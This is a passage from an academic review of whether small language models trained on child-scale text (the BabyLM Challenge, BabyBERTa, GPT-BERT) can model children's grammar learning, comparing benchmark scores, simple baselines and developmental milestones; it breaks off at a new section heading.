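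The amount of data in the claim matters, however. If nativists say that word order is unlearnable from *10 million* words without inborn grammar, A is a counterexample but B is not, since B was close to guessing at that point. For passives at 10 million words, B is a counterexample and A is not. A model used as an existence proof may therefore learn something earlier than children do, but not later, while a model of children's development should learn it at about the same point as they do. B's early success with passives makes it a stronger existence proof but a worse model of a child.

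Warstadt and Bowman also hold that positive results from such models are more meaningful than negative ones, because a network may fail for reasons unrelated to children. The objection about shortcuts in the tests, which the next section examines, applies directly to these positive results. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also call a positive result inconclusive if the task does not reflect acquisition, but this objection is weaker here because an existence proof is not meant to describe how children learn.

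The dispute is partly hypothetical because, according to Bazin and colleagues, no small model has yet shown that syntax can be learned without language-specific constraints. They add that the models' failures do not show that such constraints are necessary. Networks have general preferences, so even a clear success would count only against the need for language-specific constraints, not the need for constraints in general.

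### Possible explanations and actual ones

Philosophers of science distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which describe how something could come about, from *how-actually* explanations, which identify the mechanism that produces it. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Raphaël Millière argues that models designed to be cognitively and developmentally plausible could in principle supply how-possibly explanations of parts of language acquisition. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) extends this idea, arguing that results from models should change how confident linguists are about what is necessary or impossible in acquisition.

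Moving from "possibly" to "actually" requires a further inference, and Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin warned in 2023 that researchers often get it wrong. If a model works as a child's mind does, it should behave as children do, so a model that behaves differently does not work that way. But a model that behaves as children do may still work differently, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution even when a model passes a good test.

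Matching children's learning curves does not establish that a model learns as they do, any more than matching their final scores does. In the invented example, the comparison with children rules out B, but A may master word order early because neighbouring words are easy for a network to predict, while children do so because they want to know who did what to whom. A match at many points, on many constructions, would still be better evidence than a match at the end, because a model with the wrong mechanism would have had more chances to differ from children.

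Some researchers doubt how much can be learned from developmental comparisons. Pinker thought in 1979 that a theory explaining how children manage to learn language at all might be a more promising first step than one describing the course of their learning. Children's memory, motivation and motor skills develop at the same time as their grammar, so what they say at a given age is compatible with many theories of what they know. Salhan (2025), in *Linguistics in the Age of Language Models*, thinks researchers should ideally compare the training of models with children's development, but finds it unclear what they can infer from matching model checkpoints to developmental stages.

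Dupoux treats the adult end state and the course of development as separate puzzles, but also as two sides of the same phenomenon. A solution to the first may explain part of the second, and researchers can use records of development to break the larger problem into smaller goals. This seems a reasonable answer to Pinker. A learner that cannot reach the end state is a poor starting point for explaining the stages, but once several learners can reach it, or come equally close, we have to choose between them by comparing their stages with children's.

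Theory alone can establish that a class of languages is unlearnable under certain conditions, and a single successful model can refute a claim that something is unlearnable. Neither result shows what children know at age three. Yang's equation can predict an order of acquisition, but someone must first count the relevant sentences in children's input, and the predicted order can be checked only against records of real children.

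## What the scores at the end of training show

Most of the evidence on how much grammar small models learn comes from tests of finished models, mainly BLiMP. The best BabyLM entry scores 86.1% on it, a few points below an adult. A list of one-line rules, such as checking whether a sentence begins with "only" or which of two sentences is shorter, scores 84.35%.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-BERT, which won both text-only tracks in 2024, scored 81.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. Its developers, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, trained one network both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. A masked model makes its guess at the position of the hidden word, one position later than a next-word model does, so they moved the masked guesses one position earlier. This let a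 single set of outputs serve both tasks. They used about one training batch in eight for next-word prediction.

The human figures come from 20 paid evaluators, who each judged 335 pairs, five from each of the 67 sets. Individual evaluators agreed with the benchmark about 89% of the time, and their majority vote agreed with it 96% of the time. GPT-BERT scores 2.5 points below the individual figure and 10 points below the majority vote. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the majority vote may be the more accurate baseline because each evaluator saw so few pairs. The majority vote also cancels out lapses of attention, which a program doesn't have. Even so, Bazin and colleagues treat a score near 90% as high in their own comparison.

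GPT-BERT did far worse on EWoK, a test of common-sense knowledge where guessing scores 50%. It got 58.4%, the best result of the year, and most other entries scored close to chance.

In 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes through the data and began to rank models separately for accuracy on language tasks and for human likeness. They also retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline under the new rules. In the 100-million-word track, no leading entry matched it. According to Charpentier and colleagues, one version of the baseline averaged 63.0 on accuracy, against 58.4 for the winning entry. Another version reached 26.5 on human likeness, against 20.4 for the winner. Human-likeness scores are mostly correlations, so they can fall below zero.

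Entries beat the baselines in the 10-million-word track, but none led on both measures. The most accurate entry scored 58.3 on accuracy and 8.4 on human likeness, while the most human-like entry scored 53.2 and 31.5. On BLiMP alone, the most accurate entries in the two tracks scored 71% and 77%, nine or ten points below GPT-BERT's results the year before. The cap on repetition is one likely reason for the drop.

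*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, one of the early papers reporting 2026 results, tests models that learn to split words into pieces during training. The best of them scored 78.22% on BLiMP with 100 million words and 68.80% with 10 million, compared with 74.73% and 65.23% for the organisers' baseline, a standard next-word model of the GPT-2 design. On the human-likeness tests, the new models did worse than the baselines, which did not do well either. In the multilingual track, the best English BLiMP score by September was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French-only model that scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. These last two scores are not comparable, because the difficulty of such a test depends on which sentence pairs its designers chose.

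A separate competition for Chinese shows how much a team can raise a score by adding the right training text. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 teams that trained models on at most 102 million words. One group of tests used pairs of statements about Chinese characters, such as a true and a false claim that two characters sound alike. The organisers' own small models scored about 52%. The winner scored 91.56%, after its developers had added 6.76 million words of facts about pronunciation, character structure and grammar to the training text. It scored 59.98% on the general language tasks, about the same as the other leading entries. Its knowledge of pronunciation extended to character pairs the developers had not supplied, but its knowledge of character structure depended much more on which facts they had included.

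### Most of the gain comes before 10 million words

Bazin and colleagues compared results from the first three BabyLM rounds with those of related studies and found that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. The table gives BLiMP scores for models of the same design trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The last column gives the 10-million-word model's gain over random guessing as a share of the 100-million-word model's gain.

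| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words | Share of gain by 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa (2021), Wikipedia text | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-2 design, 2025 baseline | 66% | 75% | 64% |
| SubSegGPT, 2026 entry | 69% | 78% | 67% |
| SubSegDeBERTa, 2026 entry | 65% | 78% | 52% |

An appendix to Bazin and colleagues' review lists GPT-BERT at 71% for 10 million words, but their main text and the organisers' results both give 81%. Using the lower figure would cut the share in the last column from 86% to 58%.

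GPT-BERT gained 31 points over chance from the first 10 million words and 5 more from the next 90 million, or about 3 points per million words at first and 0.05 afterwards. Part of the early gain probably comes from the unlimited passes over the training text that the rules allowed before 2025. The three models in the table that made only ten passes had gained between 52% and 67% of their final advantage over chance by 10 million words. All the models listed therefore made most of their gain by that point, though the one at 52% did so only narrowly.

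Bazin and colleagues found that models which did badly on a construction after 10 million words did not improve much on it after 100 million. In one study, models were about equally poor at forming questions with 10 million words and with 50 million. More text mostly preserved or slightly improved what the models already did well. This suggests that the remaining errors come less from the quantity of text than from how these networks learn or what the text leaves out.

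A budget of 100 million words is therefore a loose constraint on BLiMP scores. Results from the 10-million-word track are more useful for comparisons with young children. If every tenfold increase in training text continued to add about 5 points to GPT-BERT's score, the model would need about 10 billion words to match the majority vote of adults. The gains would probably shrink along the way, in which case it would need more.

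### Simple baselines and one-line rules

Before trusting a high score, it helps to know what a learner without any grammar would get. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tried this with the oldest kind of language model. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the four words before it, by counting in its training text:

p(w₅ | w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ w₅) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄)

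The formula needs an adjustment for sequences that never occurred. A 5-gram model can't connect words more than four places apart, and it doesn't represent phrases or subjects.

They compared it with BabyBERTa, a small masked model that Philip Huebner and colleagues trained in 2021 on about 5 million tokens of conversation with children, roughly the input of a six-year-old. Because BabyBERTa has a small vocabulary, Huebner's team wrote a test called Zorro, which resembles BLiMP but has 23 sets of pairs and uses simpler words. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same conversations, one on the words themselves and one with every word replaced by its part of speech, so that "the dog sleeps" became determiner, noun, verb. They justified the replacement with evidence that infants can form such categories and that children almost never confuse them.

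| | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | 60.72% |
| 5-gram model, words | 63.44% | 50.72% |
| 5-gram model, parts of speech | 57.59% | 37.93% |
| Pairs that at least one 5-gram model got right | 83.43% | 68.32% |
| One-line rules | 93.97% | 84.35% |
| Sets on which a 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa | 11 of 23 | 23 of 67 |

BabyBERTa scores much higher on average, but on nearly half of the Zorro sets and a third of the BLiMP sets, one of the 5-gram models did better. The part-of-speech model falls below 50% on BLiMP probably in part because the two sentences in some pairs, such as those contrasting "himself" with "herself", have identical parts of speech, so the model cannot tell them apart.

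The row for pairs that at least one 5-gram model got right is weaker evidence than it looks that the tests often measure surface patterns, which is how the researchers read it. When two weak models make unrelated errors, at least one of them will often be right by chance. Two people tossing coins would get at least one right answer on 75% of the pairs. If the errors of the two 5-gram models were unrelated, we would expect about 84% on Zorro and 69% on BLiMP from their averages, very close to the figures in the table. The set-by-set comparison with BabyBERTa is better evidence for the researchers' reading.

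Part of the researchers' argument that Zorro is a weaker test than BLiMP also relies on an error. They report the word model's score on Zorro as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score, and contrast it with the 60.5% that a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news scored on BLiMP. The word model's correct score is 63.44%, so the contrast almost disappears. The rest of their evidence still supports the conclusion, because the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on a larger share of the sets in Zorro than in BLiMP, and simple rules solve more of Zorro.

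For those rules, the researchers looked at each set of pairs and wrote down a one-line procedure for picking the right sentence. One Zorro set tests whether the verb agrees with the subject across a prepositional phrase, as in "the lie on the foot is flat", where "lie" is a noun. The rule has two steps:

1. Check whether the second word ends in *s*.
2. Check whether the third word from the end, counting the full stop as a word, is "are", "were" or "do". Choose the sentence in which both checks succeed or both fail.

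In the example, "lie" does not end in *s* and the third word from the end is "is", so both checks fail and the rule accepts the sentence. If "is" were changed to "are", only the second check would succeed, and the rule would reject the sentence. The rule scores 98.4%, and most of its errors are on irregular plurals such as "feet" and "children", while BabyBERTa scores 72.85%.

Other rules are even simpler. In one Zorro set, the right sentence always begins with "only", and in another it always contains "more" or "fewer". Rules of this kind solve 14 of Zorro's 23 sets perfectly. BLiMP is harder, but choosing the shorter sentence gives the right answer every time in two of its sets on pronouns such as "themselves".

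The rules show that a model could get a perfect score on these sets without any grasp of sentence structure, but they do not show that language models use such tricks. The researchers could see the answers when they wrote the rules, whereas BabyBERTa never trained on the test. BabyBERTa also scored 72.85% on the agreement set, so it was not following a rule that gets 98.4%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that models use these rules. They worry that conversation with children is so simple that surface patterns usually work there too. In almost every English sentence spoken to children that contains "himself", the only possible match earlier in the sentence is "he" or a single male noun phrase.

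BabyBERTa seems to have taken a shortcut on two related BLiMP sets by favouring "that". In the first set, the sentence with "that" is correct, as in "We know that the dog chased the cat" rather than "We know who the dog chased the cat". In the second, the sentence with "who" is correct, as in "We know who the dog chased" rather than "We know that the dog chased". BabyBERTa scored 90.9% on the first set and 29.1% on the second. When more words separated the two parts of the construction, it scored 92.1% and 14.9%. A model that always favoured "that" would score 100% and 0%. BabyBERTa's average over both sets is 60%, or 53.5% with the longer sentences, so its high score on the first set doesn't show that it had mastered the construction.

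The organisers of the first BabyLM Challenge tested more directly whether models favour surface patterns. They used the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, in which researchers teach a model to label sentences and then check which of two features decides its labels when the two conflict. One is a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other is grammatical, such as whether the main verb is in its *-ing* form. Scores run from −1 for consistent reliance on the surface feature to 1 for consistent reliance on grammar. The 2023 winner scored −0.01 after 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, and most other entries scored below zero. The organisers dropped the test after that year. It is the most direct evidence in Bazin and colleagues' review on whether small models take shortcuts, and it suggests that they usually do when the training examples allow it.

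### Sentences from the linguistics literature

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend testing models on sentences that linguists wrote to decide between theories of grammar. The LI-Adger dataset has 519 sentence types, 300 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type consists of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. In earlier experiments, many native speakers rated the sentences on a continuous scale, and researchers converted the ratings to standard deviations from the average.

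A continuous scale captures differences that a right-or-wrong test misses. One article in the collection marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as unacceptable and "Sarah counted the change accurately" as acceptable, but people rated them almost the same, at 1.21 and 1.23. They rated "Melissa seems that is happy" at −1.14 and "Melissa seems to be happy" at 1.20. A minimal-pair score gives a model one point for each pair, although only the second pair differs clearly in people's ratings.

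The researchers first arranged the dataset into 2,391 minimal pairs and scored several models as BLiMP would. Every model was further from human performance than on BLiMP. They also included a trigram model, which predicts a word from only the two words before it, and corrected its sentence scores for length and for rare words:

SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − log p₁(s)) / length of s

Here p(s) is the trigram model's probability for the sentence, and p₁(s) is the product of the separate frequencies of its words. With this correction, called the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), the trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to a larger neural model trained on 10 million words. The researchers point out that if success is more informative than failure, a trigram model would be as good a model of acquisition as BabyBERTa. But the trigram model had the advantage of 100 million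 words of training data, about twenty times as many as the version of BabyBERTa trained on conversations with children.

Their second test was new. If people judge structure, their ratings should hardly depend on which of the eight versions of a sentence type they see. For each type, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the eight ratings, and did the same for each model's probabilities after putting them on the same scale. The averages were:

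| Judge | Average variation within a sentence type |
|---|---|
| People | 0.288 |
| Trigram model, plain log probability | 0.331 |
| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia, the steadiest neural model | 0.451 |
| RoBERTa, 10 million words | 0.518 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.599 |

The neural models' scores for the same structure varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as people's, and the variation grew with training. The neural models also agreed much more with one another than with people. This is some evidence that the models' probabilities depend more on particular words than human judgements do.

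However, it is weak evidence about grammar. The human figure for each sentence averages many people's ratings, which smooths out individual reactions to particular words, while a sentence's probability always depends on how common its words are. The trigram model without any correction captures the least about sentence structure, yet it is the steadiest model in the table, and the same model with the correction is the least steady. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues themselves say that a good result on one test or another is not enough to support a positive conclusion. They also acknowledge that the dataset is smaller than BLiMP and is not labelled by grammatical phenomenon, and that all their tests were in English.

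### The case for the tests

Minimal pairs have an advantage over the LI-Adger comparison. Jennifer Hu and colleagues argued in 2026 that the probability of a sentence depends mostly on its meaning. Bazin and colleagues conclude that comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning cancels most of that effect and leaves the difference in grammar. A model's preference for "the dogs sleep" over "the dogs sleeps" is therefore easier to interpret than its probability for "the dogs sleep" alone. BLiMP's designers also accepted only sets of pairs on which people largely agreed. They knew that their templates sometimes generate odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that the oddness affects both sentences in a pair equally. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues are not convinced, and cite research in which implausible meanings changed people's judgements even when they had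 to choose between two sentences.

Neural models also do much better than 5-gram models on the tests that matter most. BabyBERTa beat both 5-gram models on 12 Zorro sets and 44 BLiMP sets. The 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news scored 60.5% on BLiMP, while GPT-BERT scored 86.1% after training on about a thirtieth as much text. The difference is clearest in BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the subject comes right before the verb, and the news model scored close to the neural models. In the other two, another noun comes between them, as in "the owner of the dogs sleeps". The neural models did not fall far below chance on these sets, but the news model did, because it favors "sleep" right after "dogs".

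So a high score on those two sets is good evidence that a model keeps track of a noun over some distance, but not yet that it uses sentence structure, because the subject is always the first noun in both sets. A model that made the verb agree with the first noun would do equally well, but would go wrong in a sentence like "near the dogs the owner sleeps". Only a test containing such sentences could distinguish that rule from one based on sentence structure. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that about half of BLiMP's sets can't separate neural models from a 5-gram model.

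A low score can also partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary. BabyBERTa scores 18 points lower on BLiMP than on Zorro, partly because BLiMP contains words that never appeared in the conversations with children it was trained on. The BabyLM organisers have since removed test items with words that occur fewer than twice in the training corpora they provide.

The organisers have also added tests every year, partly to keep teams from tuning their models to BLiMP, and they hide some of these until two weeks before the deadline. Since 2025, models have had to choose a past tense for invented verbs like "veed", and the organisers compare their preferences with people's. Another test describes objects going into and out of numbered boxes and checks whether the model can tell what each box contains. Guessing scores 20% on it, and the best of the 2026 subword models got 22.28%. An award-winning 2025 paper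 by Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer, and found that models trained on 100 million words fall well short of children. The newer tests answer part of the criticism, but so far models have scored high only on BLiMP.

### Adults as the target

Bazin and colleagues compare models with adults, and a reviewer questioned whether this is fair when the subject is how infants learn. They reply that the adult baseline is appropriate because children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

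This is reasonable for the 100-million-word track, but the reply has two weaknesses. Fifty million words by age five is near the top of the published range, and Frank's average would put a five-year-old at 34 million. BLiMP also includes sets on some constructions that English-speaking children master late, including two that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues identify: passives and sentences like "John tried to win", in which one noun is the subject of two verbs. BLiMP's human scores come only from adults, so we can't tell from them how many of these sets a five-year-old would get right.

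Adult performance is the wrong target for the 10-million-word track. At Frank's average rate, a child has heard 10 million words by about eighteen months, when most children are only starting to combine words. After training on that many words, GPT-BERT scored 81.2%, which is 15 points below the adults' majority vote but probably far above what any toddler would score if toddlers could take the test. A model can therefore be too weak to count as a competent speaker and too advanced to resemble a child who has heard as many words. Comparing its score only with that of adults can't reveal the second problem. To detect it, researchers need to know which constructions children understand and use at eighteen months, three years and five years.

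## What children know at which age

By three, most children learning English put their words in the right order and add *-s* to make plurals. Some still misunderstand passive sentences such as "Matthew was loved by Diana" at six. Researchers know this from transcripts of children's speech, checklists that parents fill in, and experiments. The age they assign to an ability often depends on which of these methods they used.

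### Transcripts, checklists and experiments

The best-known transcripts come from the early 1960s, when the psychologist Roger Brown and his colleagues recorded three American children under the code names Adam, Eve and Sarah. In *A First Language* (1973), Brown traced 14 grammatical morphemes, the endings and small words that adjust a basic meaning, such as *-ing*, plural *-s*, *in* and *the*. He counted a morpheme as mastered when a child used it correctly 90% of the times it was required, so "John like cake" would count as an error for the *-s* in "likes". The children mastered the morphemes in almost the same order, which Brown attributed to how complex each one's meaning and grammar are. Speech samples from 21 other children, aged 16 to 40 months, later showed much the same order.

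Brown's transcripts are now part of CHILDES, and researchers have been able to search them by computer since the 1990s. A search finds only what a child happened to say while the recorder was running, so it can miss rare constructions that the child knows. According to *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition*, a review of how children's input shapes their learning, full passives such as "the baby was saved by the fireman" made up 0.005% of the sentences that adults addressed to Brown's children, or one in 20,000. A child who knew the construction and used it as often as adults do might never use it in front of a researcher. CHILDES also contains a lot of the children's own speech, but Bazin and colleagues point out that researchers often train models on the archive as if it were all speech to children.

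Parents hear far more of what a child says than any researcher does, so the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI, asks them to mark words on a fixed list. For children up to 18 months old, the form can cover both the words a child understands and the words they say, while for children between 16 and 30 months it covers only the words they say (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026, *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*). *Parent report of early child language*, an article from the International Association for the Study of Child Language, reports that the CDI has versions in more than 100 languages and dialects. It also describes Wordbank, a Stanford database with more than 80,000 completed checklists in 38 languages, from which researchers can work out the age at which half of children say a given word. Parents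 can easily notice a child saying "ball", but they have to guess whether a silent infant understands it.

Eye movements give better evidence about infants. In a typical experiment, a child sees a ball and a shoe side by side and hears "Look at the ball!", while a camera records where the child looks. *Gazing Into Language Development* puts the first signs of word recognition at six to nine months, well before the first spoken words at about twelve. Frank and colleagues pooled 26 such datasets, covering 2,555 English-learning children between six months and six years old. Older children found the right picture faster and looked at it more consistently. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of age, so it improved about as much between ages one and two as between two and four. Because recognition improves gradually, the age at which children "know" a word depends on where researchers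 set the threshold.

Experimenters also use invented words to test whether children can extend a pattern beyond the examples they have heard. In Jean Berko's 1958 study, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children saw a picture of a creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and completed the sentence "There are two…". Among children aged five and over, 97% said "wugs", compared with 76% of younger children. Only 30% to 40% of any age group gave the correct plurals of harder words such as "gutch". Generativists, who believe that children learn formal rules, emphasise the high scores, while constructivists, who believe that children generalise from stored phrases, emphasise the differences between words. A child can copy "bugs" and "mugs" to make "wugs", but has few similar words to help with "gutch".

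### What English-speaking children know by three or four

Children understand English word order before they can use it freely. *Do two and three year old children use an incremental first-NP-as-agent bias* cites an experiment in which 21-month-olds heard sentences such as "the bunny is glorping the duck" and took the bunny to be the one acting. They could not have memorised the sentence, because "glorp" is a made-up verb. The encyclopedia calls this effect fragile. Most children cannot produce such sentences themselves until around their third birthday, unless they can fit the new verb into a phrase they already use, such as "he's eating it". Researchers who relied on speech alone would therefore date children's knowledge of word order more than a year later than researchers who tracked their eyes. Charles Yang (2010) cites a similar result, that children who still speak in clipped phrases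 understand full English sentences better than phrases like their own.

Researchers also disagree about when children have a category such as "determiner", the class that includes "a" and "the". Some find evidence in transcripts that children combine determiners freely with nouns from the start, as they would if they were using a rule. Others think the same kind of data fit memorised pairs such as "the cup" and "the ball". A few think the transcripts are compatible with both views. So even if a model matches children's use of "a" and "the" in Vázquez Martínez and Yang's determiner tests, that may not show whether the children are using a rule.

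Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say that children establish the core rules of inflection before age three. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's chart *Grammatical Morphemes in Order of Acquisition* gives about four as the age by which children typically have all 14 of Brown's morphemes, from *-ing*, the first, to the shortened auxiliary in "Mommy's crying", the last. Berko found that about a quarter of under-fives could not make the plural of "wug". These ages conflict less than they seem to, because a child may use an ending at two and a half, use it reliably at four and extend it to every new word only later.

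English- and Dutch-speaking children often leave out verb endings, as in "Dolly eat it", while Italian- and Spanish-speaking children rarely do. *The ubiquity of frequency effects* attributes this to the bare verbs that English-speaking children constantly hear in sentences such as "Let Dolly eat it". A model that learned as children do should therefore make this error often when trained on English and rarely when trained on Spanish.

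### The passive and other late constructions

Children learning English are late to acquire passives, clefts, control structures such as "John tried to win", word-forming endings such as *-ness*, and datives such as "give Teddy the frog". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues give no ages for these, but for control and clefts they cite a 1969 book by Carol Chomsky about children from 5 to 10. Children understand datives better when the recipient is a name ("Teddy") than when it is a phrase ("the Teddy"). The recipient is a name in 94% of the datives that adults address to children.

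Researchers have studied the passive much more, but the ages they report for it differ by years. Nguyen and Pearl (2021), in *The link between lexical semantic features and children's comprehension*, combined 12 experiments on full English passives. For each verb, they took the age of the youngest group that did better than chance. By that standard, children understand the passives of "hug" ("Matthew was hugged by Diana"), "carry", "kick" and "wash" at three, those of "find" and "forget" between four and five, and those of "love" and "remember" at five. For 20 of the 50 verbs, no experiment had found an age at which children succeeded.

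*Experiencer troubles* (2022) gives later ages, about four to five for action verbs and six or more for verbs like "love". Both accounts draw on a 1985 study by Michael Maratsos and colleagues. Its five-year-olds did better than chance on passives of "love", which is why Nguyen and Pearl chose five, but even its seven-year-olds had trouble with passives of such verbs. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds heard a sentence and were asked "who did it?". They were right 67% of the time for passives of action verbs and 40% for other passives, compared with about 90% for active sentences. According to *Developing Abstract Representations of Passives*, some eight-year-olds still take "the monkey was seen by Sandra" to mean that the monkey saw Sandra.

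The delay is not universal. In *A large-scale cross-linguistic investigation of the acquisition of passive*, Armon Lotem, Haman and colleagues (2016) tested five-year-olds in 11 languages, most of them European. The children understood short passives, which leave out the person acting, fairly easily in every language, but their understanding of full passives varied so much that the researchers rejected mastery by five as a universal milestone. *Lexical and grammatical development in trilingual speakers of isiXhosa, English and Afrikaans* cites reports of three-year-olds using passives spontaneously in isiZulu and Sesotho, two languages of southern Africa. In *Children's syntactic representation of the transitive constructions in Mandarin Chinese*, two-year-olds understood full passives slightly better than chance.

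These results bear on why English-speaking children learn passives late. Kenneth Wexler and others have argued that children's brains cannot handle the grammar of passives until age six or seven, however much language they hear. On this view, younger children who seem to understand passives are treating "broken" in "the toy was broken" as an adjective. *Experiencer troubles* objects that children understand the passive of "held" early, though it makes a poor adjective, and that of "remembered" late, though it makes a better one, which is the opposite of what this view would lead us to expect. The Sesotho evidence is also hard to reconcile with a fixed biological timetable. Adults use passives about ten times as often in Sesotho as in English, which suggests that English-speaking children learn them late partly because they hear so few.

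A rough calculation shows how few. Suppose that all the speech around a child resembles what Brown's children heard, at five words a sentence. On the range of word counts already given, a child hears 0.72 to 7.2 million sentences by the age of three, of which one in 20,000 is a full passive:

720,000 / 20,000 = 36 and 7,200,000 / 20,000 = 360

A hundred million words of the same speech would contain about 1,000 passives. The same amount of text from Wikipedia and novels probably contains many more, so two learners can get the same number of words but very different amounts of evidence about the passive.

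### Different words, similar grammars

Young children's grammar is similar even when their vocabularies differ widely. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues studied recordings of six children between the ages of one and three in the Providence Corpus. On average, any two of these children shared fewer than 20 of their first 100 words and about 40% of their first 1,000, which is the most words a three-year-old is likely to know. The children still had similar word order, categories and core inflections by then, and made similar errors. The researchers conclude that children learn words by rote, one at a time, but must generalise over them to learn grammar, and that benchmarks such as BLiMP mix the two kinds of learning.

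The low figure for shared words may be partly due to the method. Mayor and Plunkett, in *Shared understanding and idiosyncratic expression in early vocabularies*, analysed CDI checklists for 14,607 children in five countries and found that early vocabularies overlap a great deal. Beyond 100 words, children's vocabularies overlapped more in the words they understood than in the words they said. Checklists probably raise the overlap because they include only a fixed set of words, while recordings lower it because they miss words that a child knows but did not say. The contrast with grammar doesn't depend on the exact figure. Researchers could test models for the same contrast by training several on different samples of speech. The models' vocabularies may differ, but their grammars should agree as closely as children's do.

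### Ages converted into words heard

The word totals in the table are each age in months multiplied by Frank's lower and upper rates, 100,000 and a million words a month. The ages for complex questions and for "himself" come from child studies collected in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on the same constructions.

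| What children learning English can do | Usual age | Words heard by then, low rate | Words heard by then, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise some familiar words | 6–9 months | 0.6–0.9 million | 6–9 million |
| Say their first words | about 12 months | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Understand word order with an invented verb | 21 months | 2.1 million | 21 million |
| Use word order with an invented verb | about 3 years | 3.6 million | 36 million |
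| Use major word categories and core inflections | by 3 years | 3.6 million | 36 million |
| Understand passives of "hug" better than chance | 3 years | 3.6 million | 36 million |
| Use all 14 of Brown's morphemes | about 4 years | 4.8 million | 48 million |
| Form complex yes/no questions | 3–5 years | 3.6–6 million | 36–60 million |
| Understand passives of "love" better than chance | 5 years | 6 million | 60 million |
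| Interpret "himself" almost as adults do | about 6 years | 7.2 million | 72 million |
| Understand control and cleft sentences | between 5 and 10 years | 6–12 million | 60–120 million |

A budget of 100 million words is about 3 times what a three-year-old has heard at the high rate and 28 times at the low rate. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that children hear 10 million words a year, and claim that they learn inflection and word order from about a tenth of the budget. At that rate, a three-year-old has heard 30 million words, so the claim fits only what children know by about their first birthday. The claim is safer at lower rates, because children take longer to hear a tenth of the budget. For the constructions in the table that children learn last, the budget is not clearly too large, because a child at the high rate has heard 100 million words by age eight.

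Each row combines a typical age with an extreme rate of input, and a child who hears very little may reach some of these milestones later than the table indicates. The relative spacing of the milestones depends less on the rate. At any constant rate, a child hears about 3.4 times as many words by the age of six as by 21 months (72 / 21 ≈ 3.4). If a model understood word order after 2 million words, researchers could expect it to master "himself" at around 7 million, without knowing how much any particular child hears.

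### Milestones that suit a model

A milestone is useful for testing a model only if researchers have defined success. Brown's 90% criterion is clear, and researchers can apply it to a model by counting how often it prefers "John likes cake" to "John like cake". "Better than chance" is a weaker criterion. A model that chose the right sentence 55% of the time over thousands of pairs would meet it, although nobody would say it had mastered the construction. A group of a few dozen children would have to score much further above chance to meet the same criterion.

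The age range must also be narrow. Estimates of when children learn the English passive range from three to eight years, depending on the verb and the criterion. In words heard, that is from 3.6 million at the low rate to 96 million at the high one, and almost any BabyLM model that learned the passive would do so within that range. The passive of "hug" alone has a narrower range, and comparing "hug" with "love" is a better test still, because a model has to learn the two passives in the order children do.

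Finally, the test has to work on a model. Berko's method transfers easily, since a program can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "two wugs" and "two wug". Picture tasks are harder to convert. A child who points to the right picture for "Matthew was hugged by Diana" has worked out who did the hugging, whereas a model that assigns this sentence a higher probability than "Matthew was hug by Diana" may have learned only which verb form follows "was". Yang and colleagues train models on 10, 30 and 50 million words to cover the range of estimates of how many words a five-year-old has heard, but warn that differences between the tests rule out a direct numerical comparison with children.

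Tests of adults cannot replace data on what children know at each age. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports that surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual language model, predicts how adults read Spanish but adds almost nothing to an explanation of when children learn Spanish nouns.

Comparing children and models by word count also assumes that only the number of words heard changes as a child grows. Researchers can test this by studying children who begin a language late. Snedeker, Geren and Shafto (2007), for example, compared internationally adopted preschoolers with infants. *Older age of onset in child L2 acquisition can be facilitative* followed Spanish-speaking children who began learning English at different ages. The older starters mastered the English passive after four years of exposure and the younger ones after five, which the researchers attribute partly to general cognitive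 development. If they are right, the amount of language a child has heard by a milestone is an upper limit on the amount needed to reach it, and some of the delay comes from the gradual growth of memory and attention, which a language model does not go through. A model that learned the passive from fewer words than a child would then be a poor match for the child's timetable, but it could still be learning from the same evidence in a similar way.

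## Word learning in children and in models

Vocabulary is the easiest part of language to compare in children and models as they learn. Parents' checklists show which words thousands of children could say at each age, and researchers can test a model on the same words at any point in its training. Records of grammar cover fewer children and fewer constructions. Comparisons so far suggest that models learn words in a different order from children, and that children, unlike models, learn more from each word they hear as they grow older.

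### Two ways to follow a model's learning

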